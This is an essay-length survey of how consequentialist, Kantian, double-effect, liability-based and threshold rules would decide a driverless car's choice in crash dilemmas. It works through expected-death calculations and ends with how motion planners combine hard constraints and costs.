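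Age causes trouble even for a designer who counts deaths. Goodall quotes an analysis of US fatal crashes in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old driver in the other car. Suppose a driverless car must hit one of two such drivers, whose risks of death are 30% and 10%. To minimize expected deaths, it would hit the younger driver. But if the drivers have 15 and 60 years left to live, the expected losses are 4.5 and 6 years, so a car that minimizes lost years would hit the older one. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their harm estimates, partly to comply with ethics committees' requirements. Their car would be fairer in one sense, but it would also ignore information about who is likely to die.

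Oesterheld favours counting preferences in proportion to how strongly a creature has them. There is no cut-off, so even bacteria count, though less than mice, which count less than people. This approach is attractive because people's objections to a machine become part of its calculation. If nobody wants machines to kill healthy people for their organs, a preference utilitarian machine will not do it. Oesterheld accepts that such a machine might behave much like a deontologist.

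A car built on this theory would have to weigh everyone's wishes about what cars may do on pavements, as well as five people's wish to live, and those wider wishes could favour steering into the wall. But this is reassuring only about things that nobody wants. When people disagree, the stronger or more numerous preferences prevail, and a bystander could be in the minority. The designers would also have to estimate these preferences beforehand.

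### How much error the answer can stand

Suppose the designer does count deaths. The pavement scores better than the wall as long as the bystander's risk is lower than the passenger's, so the 70% estimate of the bystander's risk can be up to 20 percentage points too low without leading the car to the wrong choice. The pavement scores better than braking as long as each pedestrian's risk is above 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 23%.

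These margins are about as large as the variation in data on pedestrian deaths. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) reproduces British figures from 108 crashes, in which 13% of the injuries at 40 to 50 km/h were fatal, and 11% at 50 to 60 km/h. *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre* (Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues, 2010) covers 37 pedestrians hit at an average of 49.5 km/h, of whom 24% died. If each pedestrian's risk of death is 13%, braking scores 0.39 and beats the pavement option, but at 24% it scores 0.72 and narrowly loses.

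The comparison is rough because speeds in the second study ranged from 28 to 93 km/h, and with only nine deaths the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 40%. A model wrong about the pedestrians will probably be wrong about the bystander too, since both are people on foot hit by a car. If it overstates both risks by the same factor, swerving onto the pavement is still the better choice under the rule. The choice depends mostly on the ratio between the two risks, which depends on how much more speed the car loses by braking in a straight line than by swerving.

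Miscounting people can matter as much as misestimating injuries. Suppose there is a chance q that a second person is standing unseen behind the bystander and faces the same 70% risk. The pavement's score rises to 0.7 × (1 + q), which exceeds the wall's 0.9 when q is above about 29%.

In many real crashes, the passenger's risk would also be much lower than 90%. Pickering and Burnham use crash-test data for a 2010 Toyota Yaris that hit a rigid barrier at 56 km/h. The front of the car crumpled by 56 cm, 3 cm less than it would take for damage to begin reaching the passenger compartment. Pedestrians don't have a crumple zone to protect them. A harm-minimising car should choose the wall if the passenger's risk falls below 70%, so it may sacrifice bystanders less often than the pavement example suggests.

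### What injury prediction can deliver

Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from how much a crash changes a person's speed. When two road users collide, the lighter one's speed changes more. If a 1,400 kg car at 50 km/h hits a stationary 70 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car. Separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, fitted to US crash records, then convert the change into a probability of serious injury. The car can calculate this quickly, but the result is not a risk of death, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

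They ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk. Their planner put pedestrians and cyclists at lower risk by its own estimates, but in the simulated crashes, the harm to these groups was similar under both planners. They attribute such differences between predicted risk and simulated harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

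Estimating the probability of a crash has become faster, and the program in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) is fast enough for a car to use while driving. It covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and assigns a severity to each pair of circles that might touch, so a front-to-side crash can count as worse than a front-to-rear one. In their demonstration, though, severity depends on kinetic energy, which doesn't measure injury. The method also deliberately overestimates the chance of a collision by treating vehicles as slightly larger than they are. This makes sense for a car trying to avoid everyone, but if it has to choose between two people, a larger overestimate for one of them could change the choice.

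In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), much the same team, tested what happens when a car accounts for other people's risk in ordinary driving. They simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and motorways. Compared with a car that minimised only its own risk, one that balanced its own risk against other people's lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. A car that accounted for only other people's risk did worst overall. These percentages are changes in the planner's own risk score, which includes how unsure others are about where the car is going, so they don't translate directly into injuries. The other simulated vehicles also never reacted to the car.

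There are still few records of driverless car crashes to learn from. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to predict injuries in such crashes, sorts outcomes into no injury, minor injury and anything worse. Being stopped or parked was associated with no injury, and afternoon crashes tended to be more serious. Patterns like the link with afternoons may help a safety regulator, but they cannot help a car choose between hitting a bystander and hitting a wall, because the time of day is the same in both cases.

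### A harm-minimising car and one that stays on course

Pickering and Burnham compared two programs in the same simulated emergencies. In each, a car is braking hard and will hit a rigid barrier 10 metres ahead unless it steers onto a path where there may be pedestrians. One program picks the outcome with the lower injury cost. The other, which they call deontological, always stays on course. The emergencies differed in the car's initial speed and the numbers of occupants and pedestrians.

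Their cost function has five levels of severity, with weights of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person. One injury at the fourth level therefore counts as much as 16 at the third. They chose such steep increases so that the car would avoid severe crashes, but the ratio of 16 is a moral judgement, even though it looks like an engineering parameter, and nothing in the crash data shows that it is right.

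In the paper's worked example, a car with two occupants hits something at 17.3 m/s and must choose the option with the lowest score. The barrier crash falls between two levels, 29% at the third and 71% at the fourth, so the paper's formula gives about 417 per occupant, or 834 in total. The paper instead gives 390, which is the result if the two percentages are swapped. Hitting two pedestrians scores 476, so the car hits the barrier under the published figure but steers into the pedestrians under the corrected one. It would even steer into three pedestrians, which scores 715. An arithmetic error can therefore change who dies even though the car still follows its rule.

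In the published totals, the harm-minimising program scored 1,096 for harm with one occupant and 1,531 with two, against 1,406 and 2,150 for the program that stays on course. A program that always picks the less harmful option cannot end up with a higher total, so the direction of the result was certain in advance. About three quarters of the published gap, or about half after correcting the slip, comes from cases with no pedestrians, in which the stay-on-course program drives into the barrier beside an empty path. A deontologist does not have to accept that rule, because a constraint against steering at people permits steering onto an empty path.

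### Helmets, bystanders and people who step into the road

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The one wearing a helmet would have a 20% risk of death, and the one without a helmet 30%. Under the formula, the car would hit the rider with the helmet. Goodall, who raises this case, adds that the formula would also direct the car toward vehicles with better safety ratings. Many people would find this unfair, because it targets those who took steps to protect themselves.

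A consequentialist might reply that such choices are very rare, so nobody has a reason to stop wearing a helmet, which still protects its wearer in every other crash. They might also reply that designers can leave helmets out of the estimate to avoid discouraging people from wearing them. But if the choices are too rare to affect anyone's behaviour, a consequentialist no longer has that reason to leave helmets out, and the car should go on hitting the careful rider. Neither reply addresses the original objection, which was that this is unfair to the rider.

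The bystander in the pavement example has a similar complaint. The car puts the bystander at a 70% risk of death to spare three people whose danger had nothing to do with the bystander. The formula would also permit using a person as a brake in the barrier case. A consequentialist can point out that each pedestrian has as much to lose as the bystander, and that dying in the road is no better than dying on the pavement.

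A consequentialist can also count the fear such crashes would cause. The fear from each crash would have to do as much harm as 0.2 deaths to make the car choose the wall, and as much as 0.5 deaths to make it brake in lane. If people refused to buy cars like this, the lives the cars would have saved would count too. These harms may well be enough to protect the bystander, but only if the public finds out. Someone who thinks the car wrongs the bystander will think so even if nobody hears about the crash. A designer could add a penalty for steering at uninvolved people, but then the formula would no longer measure only harm.

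The formula also rewards people who run into the road without looking, especially in groups. Geisslinger and colleagues respond by giving less weight to the risk to anyone responsible for the danger. In the pavement example, if the three pedestrians broke the rules and the car halves the weight of their risk, braking scores 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the car stays in its lane. Any discount above about 42% has this effect.

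Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. They also left responsibility out of their simulations, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Their work therefore provides no evidence that the discount would make anyone more careful. If the discount did not have that effect, a consequentialist would have no reason to keep it.

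### Whether rule consequentialism helps

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version from George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the rule exists for the good of mankind, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the ...". The theory seems to suit driverless cars, since a manufacturer chooses one program for a whole fleet.

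Rule consequentialism gives a better answer about helmets. Suppose a country has 100,000 motorcycle crashes a year, a helmet reduces the rider's risk of death in each from 30% to 20%, and driverless cars have to choose between hitting a rider with a helmet and one without 100 times a year. Hitting the rider with the helmet every time would save 10 lives a year. But if the policy persuaded one rider in a thousand to stop wearing a helmet, 10 more riders would die in other crashes. A rule consequentialist could reasonably program the cars to ignore helmets, and that rule would protect the rider with the helmet even in a crash that nobody hears about.

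The bystander is harder to protect in this way. One reason for a rule against entering the pavement is that sensors make mistakes. If the car swerves to avoid three pedestrians who aren't there, it causes 0.7 expected deaths and saves no one. If they are there, swerving causes 0.5 fewer expected deaths than braking. So "always brake in lane" does better only if more than 42% of such detections are false, and a car that unreliable should not be on the road. A rule of always choosing the wall over the pavement needs a separate argument. If a fleet had 100 such crashes a year, the rule would cause 20 more deaths, and a rule consequentialist would have to show that people's trust in pavements was worth that many lives.

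Oesterheld thinks rule consequentialism is unstable. If we choose rules by the consequences of following them, the best rule is to do whatever has the best consequences, which is ordinary consequentialism. If we choose rules in some other way, such as by how easy they are to apply, then once they are fixed the machine is following a deontological system that sometimes makes things worse.

The usual answer for people is that we follow complicated rules badly. We misjudge consequences, make exceptions for ourselves, and have to teach the rules to our children, so a society that tried to follow only the rule "do whatever is best" might do worse than one with simpler rules. Much of this doesn't apply to a car, which can store a rule with hundreds of exceptions and won't add others for its own benefit. Sensor errors and the public's reaction are still reasons to prefer simple rules, but people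 can react only to exceptions they know about. A rule consequentialist might therefore accept a program that keeps the car off the pavement except in one kind of crash too rare for the public to notice. In that crash, the bystander would have no more protection than the original formula gave them.

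## Giving the machine a nonconsequentialist rule

A designer who wants to protect the bystander even in a crash nobody hears about has to build that protection into the rule itself. Researchers have turned several nonconsequentialist ideas into rules a computer could apply, but these rules lead to different choices in the pavement example, and some protect the bystander less than the ideas behind them would suggest.

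### Whether everyone could act the same way

Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher, held that you should act only on a maxim that you could will as a law for everyone. A maxim states an action and its purpose. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe promises to repay, and a false promise would no longer get anyone money. Kant therefore concluded that nobody may make such a promise.

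Kant's test of maxims looks like a test of consistency, which computers are good at. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways to build it. The first deduces actions directly from facts. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. The third treats moral deliberation as something like revising a set of beliefs to keep it coherent. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers concedes that the consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

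Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, give a more detailed test. They want to avoid programs that weigh duties by asking ethicists for their intuitions, and they treat the programmer, rather than the machine, as the agent. The programmer tests an action plan, which says that certain reasons C justify a certain action A. Their example is a shopper who steals a watch because the shopper would like a new one and can get away with taking it. The plan passes only if

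◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

where a is the agent, P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it. In words, the agent must be able to believe that the reasons could still hold, and the action still go ahead, if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. The thief can't believe this, because if everyone stole watches that were easy to steal, the shop would lock them up.

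People could try to cheat by describing their plans too narrowly. Suppose an ambulance driver with no patient on board uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss. Few drivers are ever in that position, so the siren would still work if all of them did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description of the plan that is true to the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to pick up children from day care, the real reason is that being on time is important, and a plan based on that reason fails.

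A plan must also respect autonomy, which means it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent. Killing or seriously injuring someone is a clear violation, since it interferes with almost anything the person might plan to do. Consequences matter only for choosing among the actions that pass both tests, and the agent must take one of those with the highest expected utility.

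Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply the tests to a car. They use logic to establish what must be true for a plan to be ethical, and machine learning or surveys can help find out whether it is true. In their example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another driver is following close behind. If the car doesn't brake, nobody can rationally believe that the pedestrian's plans will survive, so driving on violates the pedestrian's autonomy. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but it is possible that it won't, "even if this is improbable". Braking therefore violates nobody's autonomy, and the car must brake.

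By that reasoning, no option in the pavement example violates autonomy. The chance that nobody dies is about 22% if the car brakes, 30% if it swerves onto the pavement and 10% if it hits the wall. The generalisation test doesn't seem to exclude any option either, since swerving would still spare the pedestrians if every car did it in such an emergency. The choice then depends on utility alone, so the car swerves onto the pavement, with 0.7 expected deaths, as it would have without the Kantian tests.

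If every risk in the table rises to 100%, each option is certain to kill someone, and only the wall could pass, provided that the passenger had given informed consent to being sacrificed. The rule completely protects the bystander against certain death but not at all against a 99% risk of it.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a newer logic that evaluates an action together with its purpose. In one example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get money for a trip. The program tests the case in which everyone who wants travel money does the same, and it derives a contradiction because Karli would will both that the promise is a way to get the money and that it isn't. Olson proves similar results about murdering a rival for a job and about never helping anyone, without giving the program the premise that lying or murder is wrong.

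Somebody still has to give the program facts, and one of these is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. In reality, people keep believing such promises even though many are broken. Olson acknowledges the problem, which Powers had noticed in 2006, and proposes adding ways to express "few" and "most". Somebody also has to describe the maxim. If they describe Jan's murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the program may permit it.

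A car's designers would face the same problem, because the same swerve could follow from two different rules. "Swerve to save the three pedestrians" seems to pass, because it would still save them if every car did it, but "Swerve to keep pavements safe" fails, because pavements would be less safe if every car did that.

### Leaving the decision to public law

Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, also starts from Kant but thinks that designers have focused on the wrong part of his theory. Kant distinguished duties of right, which other people may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not. The duty not to kill is a duty of right. The duty to help people in need is mostly a duty of virtue, because people can dispute how it applies in particular cases. For Kant, an action is right if it leaves everyone else equally free under laws that apply to all.

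Since people are equals, nobody has the authority to decide alone what everyone else's rights are. Kant thought we therefore need public institutions to define rights and settle disputes about them, and that their decisions take priority over private ethical judgement. Wright concludes that a car should follow this public system of rights rather than its designer's ethics or the preferences people report in surveys.

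Duties of right suit machines because they concern only outward conduct. Someone who keeps a contract for fear of being sued meets the legal duty as fully as someone who keeps it out of honesty. A designer therefore need not decide whether a car could have moral motives or violate a constraint in its own right.

In the footbridge case, pushing the man breaks a duty of right, while saving the five is only a duty of virtue, so Wright thinks we may not push him. The driver of the runaway trolley has duties of right towards everyone on both tracks. Wright rejects the objection that a driver who stays on course does nothing and so breaks no duty to the five, because drivers already have a legal duty to drive safely. A motorist who stays in lane and runs over five people when he could safely have changed lanes has plainly broken that duty.

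Few nonconsequentialists think a car should never change course, although Pickering and Burnham called their stay-on-course program "deontological". Foot and Kamm would both let the trolley driver turn, and Lawlor would let a car swerve into an empty space.

When duties of right conflict, as they do for the trolley's driver, Wright thinks no one can rightfully enforce either duty until a public authority settles the matter. Different places may settle it differently. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of five people illegally crossing a motorway in front of a car that could instead swerve and kill a motorcyclist. If the law makes the manufacturer pay for every death regardless of fault, one death is cheaper than five, so the car will swerve. If the law denies compensation to people who were partly at fault, the five deaths cost the manufacturer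 nothing, so the car will carry on. Wright considers both laws legitimate.

To put this into a program, a designer needs a logic that can describe and resolve conflicts between laws. Suppose a town requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and somebody puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Standard deontic logic, a logic of obligation, treats such a conflict as impossible. Wright considers two alternatives. A nonmonotonic system would use an order of preference to choose between consistent sets of obligations. A system of belief revision, which Wright is inclined to favour, would explicitly rewrite the rules until they no longer conflicted.

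The verdict on the pavement example depends on the law. If no law settles the conflict, Wright suggests violating as few rights as possible. If each death counts as one violation, the car should swerve onto the pavement, because that option has the lowest expected number of deaths, 0.7. If the law gives people on pavements an absolute right not to have cars driven at them, that option is ruled out, and the car should hit the wall, which has the next lowest expected number, 0.9.

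Under Wright's approach, a manufacturer knows whose decision to follow, but the legislators who have to make that decision get less help. Wright accepts any resolution that meets Kant's general requirements, and the motorway case suggests that many different resolutions could meet them. A manufacturer that responds only to liability law will also be minimising its own costs, and it is hard to see how that respects anyone's equal freedom.

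### Double effect as a formal test

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, break the doctrine into clauses that a program can check. An action is permissible only if:

1. it is not forbidden in itself;
2. its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, γ;
3. the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
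5. the agent would rather not be in a situation that has these bad effects.

The formal version omits the fifth clause because that clause requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. To test the fourth clause, the program deletes every statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect would still happen. Without the man on the footbridge, the trolley hits the people on the track, so his death counts as a means. Turning the trolley onto the side track would save them even if nobody were standing there, so the death of the man on that track counts as a side effect.

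In the simulations, a trolley threatens two people, each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5. Turning the trolley satisfies all four clauses, while pushing the man fails only the fourth. Simulating the turn alone took 1.1 seconds.

The method can't handle uncertainty, but expected deaths show roughly what it implies for the pavement example. Compared with braking, swerving onto the pavement prevents 0.5 expected deaths and hitting the wall prevents 0.3. Neither death is a means to saving the pedestrians. But the simulations set γ at 0.5, and neither benefit is greater than that, so both manoeuvres fail the second clause. If γ were 0.4, the car could swerve onto the pavement but not into the wall. If it were 0.2, the car could do either, and the doctrine would give no way to choose between them. The designer could also keep the car off the pavement by listing "driving onto an occupied pavement"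 among the actions forbidden in themselves. The doctrine doesn't specify what goes on this list or the value of γ.

HERA, the software library that Lindner and colleagues built, uses a different test for whether a harm is a means to a good. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, explains that one event causes another in HERA if both happen and the second would not have happened if we had switched off the first. An action is permissible only if no harmful effect causes a good one in this sense and the values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

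The two tests can give different results for the footbridge case. Suppose a programmer lists "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" as separate events, gives a negative value only to his death, and specifies that the impact stops the trolley. If his death is switched off, the impact still saves the others, so HERA's test would not count his death as a means. The programmer can fix this by giving the impact a negative value too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test avoids the problem because it removes the man himself. But removing objects causes a different problem when both effects involve the same object. If someone breaks a window with a bat, removing everything involved in the blow also removes the window.

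HERA's requirement of a positive total is also a problem because what it permits can depend on whether we score survivors as well as deaths. If we score each death as −1 and nothing else, the three options in the pavement example total −1.2, −0.7 and −0.9, so the car may do none of them. If we also score each survivor as +1, the totals become 2.6, 3.6 and 3.2, and every option passes that requirement, although the facts and the order of the options haven't changed.

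HERA also draws on the Pareto principle from economics, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds Kant's rule about treating people as ends, so a programmer can use the software to check whether an action treats a particular person as a means or as an end. But according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), people have to build HERA's causal models beforehand, and a robot cannot revise them when it meets something new. A car using HERA would therefore have no model for an unfamiliar kind of crash.

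The clause about intentions causes the most trouble for cars that learn. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. To tell them apart, an inspector needs to know what each car intends. Knowing the values it assigns to outcomes is not enough, because most people would value winning a million dollars very highly without intending to win it.

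A traditional planner has an explicit goal, so an inspector can see what it intends. A system that only maximises a reward would need extra structure, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think it is impossible to verify a complete black box. They could ask such a system to report its intentions, but would then have to trust the answer. Someone who thinks constraints exist to protect victims may wonder why the difference between the two cars matters, since the dog dies either way.

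### Claims and responsibility

Rules about the victims avoid this problem. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White recall the philosopher John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery", in which everyone receives a number. Whenever one person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it and use the organs. Fewer people die overall, and each person has a better chance of living, yet most of us find the scheme unacceptable. Hübner and White think that a car that swerves into a bystander does much the same thing, because it involves a safe person in other people's emergency.

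Their rule protects uninvolved people first and then minimises harm to those already involved. A car can apply much of it by recognising places it must not enter, such as pavements and roadside cafés. They argue that these fixed limits would also make the car easier for other drivers to predict than one that recalculates every harm.

The verdict on the pavement example depends on what "uninvolved" means, and Hübner and White offer two accounts without choosing between them. Under the first, which is based on rights, uninvolved people are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. If braking in lane counts as taking no action, this definition protects the bystander and, taken literally, the passenger too, so the car brakes, with 1.2 expected deaths. Under the second, which is based on people's claims, uninvolved people are those who can reasonably expect to be safe where they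 are and don't benefit from self-driving cars. The bystander still qualifies but the passenger doesn't, so the car hits the wall, with 0.9 expected deaths. The accounts also give different results for a motorcyclist in the next lane, who would be unaffected if the car stayed in its own lane but has chosen to take part in traffic.

Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* gives more weight to people's choices. In one case, Tom, Dick and Harry race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer towards Sven. In a second case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs and leap out in front of a car. They could not have known they were creating a danger, so Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer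 towards the one pedestrian. Lawlor would keep the vehicle off the footpath in both cases.

The difference is liability. People are liable, in Kauppinen's sense, if they voluntarily did something that they could have known might create such a danger, and could have avoided it without unreasonable sacrifice. They don't deserve to be hurt, but the risk should fall on them before it falls on anyone else. The car should minimise harm only when liability doesn't settle the matter, and even then it should ignore harms that are trivial compared with the others.

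Kauppinen thinks that even a careful user of a self-driving car is liable to a small degree, because the user knows, or should know, that cars sometimes go out of control. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose car crashes has done only what other users do, and is just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame, but that the user still chose to take the risk. But someone who needed the car to reach a hospital in time would presumably not be liable, because they had no reasonable alternative.

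Because a careful user's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might use a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and otherwise endangering the other person. In the pavement example, if nobody on foot is at fault, the car could hit the wall with probability 4/5 and otherwise swerve onto the pavement. The passenger's risk of death would be 72%, the bystander's 14%, and the expected number of deaths 0.86. If the pedestrians had run out recklessly, the car should probably brake instead, but it shouldn't if they were running from an attacker.

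A car has almost no chance of working this out. Kauppinen accepts that near-future cars won't be able to read people's minds well enough, and sees this as a reason to limit self-driving where cars mix with people, to be weighed against the lives the cars would save. The reason seems weak for crashes that leave only a second or two, because human drivers mostly react before they can judge anything, even if they may be good at judging recklessness when they have time to think. The default that the user bears more of the risk is easier to adopt, because the car only has to detect who is inside it.

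### When every option is forbidden

Some of these rules can leave the car with no permitted action, which is the fault Della Foresta complained of. If all the risks in the pavement example were certain and the passenger had not consented, all three options would violate Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle. HERA's double-effect test rules out all three when only deaths carry a value. With γ at 0.5, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version rules out the pavement and the wall, and it also rules out braking unless the designer decides that braking needs no justification.

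Kant denied that duties can conflict. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* interprets this as a demand that lawmakers remove any conflict they find. That demand is reasonable, but a car may encounter a conflict that lawmakers have not yet found, and it must still act.

A designer can avoid the gap by choosing a default action and defining the constraint relative to it. Hübner and White's rights-based account works like this if braking in lane is the default. It forbids harming people who would have been unaffected if the car had braked, so braking can never break the rule. The rule is therefore complete, but the car will brake however many people are in its lane. If thirty pedestrians in the lane each faced a 40% risk of death, the car would still brake, with 12 expected deaths, rather than swerve and expose one bystander to a 70% risk.

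Another solution is to add a second stage, so that when every option breaks a constraint, the car takes the one that breaks the fewest, or breaks them least seriously. Foot reasoned this way about the tram driver, and Wright does too in cases the law doesn't address. But Wright sees a difficulty. If justice forbids violating one person's rights to benefit many, it is not obvious why it should allow violating one person's rights to avoid violating five people's, since the one person can complain in both cases.

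I think the best answer is that the five can complain too. In the footbridge case, we can respect the man's rights by doing nothing, but the tram driver will infringe somebody's rights whatever happens. Since nobody on either track has a stronger claim, it seems reasonable to count the people on each and choose the track with fewer. This borrows a consequentialist's method, but only after the constraints have failed to decide between the options. Consequentialist rules also need a supplement when two options tie, so needing one is not a special defect of constraints.

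### Constraints and small risks

Risk is a more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge an action that carries a minuscule risk of doing so. A ban on every such risk would keep all cars off the road, since any journey might kill someone, while a ban only on actions certain to kill would almost never apply. Kim and colleagues' autonomy test is close to this second ban, as the 99% case showed. It would permit ten swerves, each with a 70% chance of killing a different bystander, although the chance that all ten survive is only about 6 in a million.

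The obvious compromise is a threshold, such as a constraint that bars any action with more than a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for views of this kind. Suppose two independent actions each carry a 6% risk. The constraint permits each one, but the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so it forbids the two together. It seems absurd that I may do each but not both. If I did twelve such actions, it would be more likely than not that someone died.

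A car's designers must decide what counts as one action. Suppose a car replans every 0.1 seconds for 1.4 seconds, and each of the 14 steps carries an independent 1% risk of killing the same cyclist. The risk at each step is well below 10%, but the risk of the whole manoeuvre is about 13%. If the program checks each step separately, it will approve a manoeuvre that it would reject as a single action.

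The same problem affects uncertainty about who is protected. Suppose Kauppinen's rule lets a car treat a pedestrian as liable when it is at least 90% sure that the person was reckless. The car is exactly 90% sure about each of three pedestrians, and the judgements are independent. It may then treat each of them as liable, even though the chance that at least one is innocent is about 27%, well above the 10% that the rule allows for each person.

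Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, and that a group is not an additional person with its own rights. If the two 6% risks fall on different people, neither person faces more than 6%, and nobody can complain about the combined 11.6%. On this view, there is no reason to add the risks.

This makes a difference in the pavement example. Suppose the threshold is 50%. If we consider people one at a time, braking is permissible because each pedestrian faces only a 40% risk, while the risks from choosing the pavement or the wall exceed the threshold. If we instead consider the chance that anyone will die, it is about 78% for braking, 70% for the pavement and 90% for the wall, so the car may do none of them. The individual approach therefore gives the car an answer, but that answer, braking, has the most expected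 deaths.

The reply does not help when the risks fall on the same person, like the cyclist. A car could add those risks up only within a single encounter, because it has no record of the risks that other cars imposed on the same cyclist last week. Considering people one at a time also places no limit on how many people the car may endanger. Exposing a thousand people to a 9% risk of death each would satisfy a 10% threshold, even though about 90 of them would die. A designer would need a second principle to rule that out, and it would probably have to count deaths.

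*In Dubious Battle*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, rejects thresholds and instead fits the ethics of killing into a broader decision-theoretic framework. A simple way to do this is to give wrongful killing an extra penalty and multiply it by the probability of wrongful killing. Two 6% risks then count twice as much as one, and splitting a forbidden action into steps no longer turns it into a series of permitted ones. The car also doesn't need to treat a 9.9% risk completely differently from a 10.1% risk.

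This works well for nonconsequentialists who think that a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose there is no wall, and the designer counts the bystander's death as ten deaths. Swerving onto the pavement then scores 7. Staying in the lane, at a 40% risk to each pedestrian, scores 6.8 with 17 pedestrians and 7.2 with 18, so the car swerves only if there are at least 18. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify killing the bystander would need an infinite penalty. But an infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a car with that rule could not drive past anyone on a pavement if there was any chance of hitting them.

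## Combining constraints and costs in one program

A designer who counts the bystander's death as ten deaths has put a nonconsequentialist idea into a formula that adds up harm. Engineers can combine consequentialist and nonconsequentialist theories this way because the software that steers a driverless car already uses both constraints and costs.

### How a motion planner chooses

A motion planner generates possible manoeuvres and discards every one that breaks a hard constraint, a condition the car must meet regardless of cost. It then compares the costs of the remaining manoeuvres, and the car starts on the one with the lowest cost. Some hard constraints come from physics, such as how sharply the car can turn before its tyres slip. Designers add others, such as a ban on touching a pedestrian. The cost function covers things the car may trade against each other, such as a late arrival and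 a jerky ride.

*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) connected this kind of software with moral philosophy. Thornton's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), treats mathematical constraints as the counterpart of deontology and costs as that of consequentialism. It uses virtue ethics to help set the weights between goals such as following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. For example, a good taxi driver and a good ambulance driver have different priorities, so their driverless replacements might need different weights.

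Thornton tested these choices on a real car, which had to get past an obstacle on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the line is a hard constraint, the car has to stop behind the obstacle and stay there. If crossing the line has a cost instead, the car can pull out when nothing is coming. J. Christian Gerdes, the engineer who supervised the thesis, later took a stricter view of traffic law, arguing in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that a driverless car should break the traffic code only when necessary to avoid a collision. A car could then cross the line to avoid hitting a cyclist, but never to save time. A planner that only added a cost for crossing the line would not reproduce this rule, because a long enough delay would outweigh the cost.

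Constraints and costs correspond only loosely to moral theories, since designers on either side can use either device. But the two devices work differently in the pavement example. A hard constraint against hitting uninvolved people removes option B and, as before, sends the car into the wall.

Counting the bystander's death twice had the same effect, but a much smaller weight is enough. If the weight is w, the car chooses the wall when 0.7w > 0.9, which means w must be above about 1.29. With a weight of 1.3, the car therefore does what it would do under an absolute ban.

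The two programs choose differently if the car carries four passengers, each with a 90% risk of death at the wall. The wall now scores 3.6. Under the ban, the car brakes, which scores 1.2, but with the weight of 1.3 it swerves onto the pavement, which scores 0.91. An inspector who tested only the original crash could not tell which program the car was running.

### When every option breaks the constraint

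A rule against exposing anyone to more than a 30% risk of death excludes all three options in the pavement example. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. Engineers usually fix it by replacing the hard constraint with a soft one, which the planner may break, but each violation adds a very large cost.

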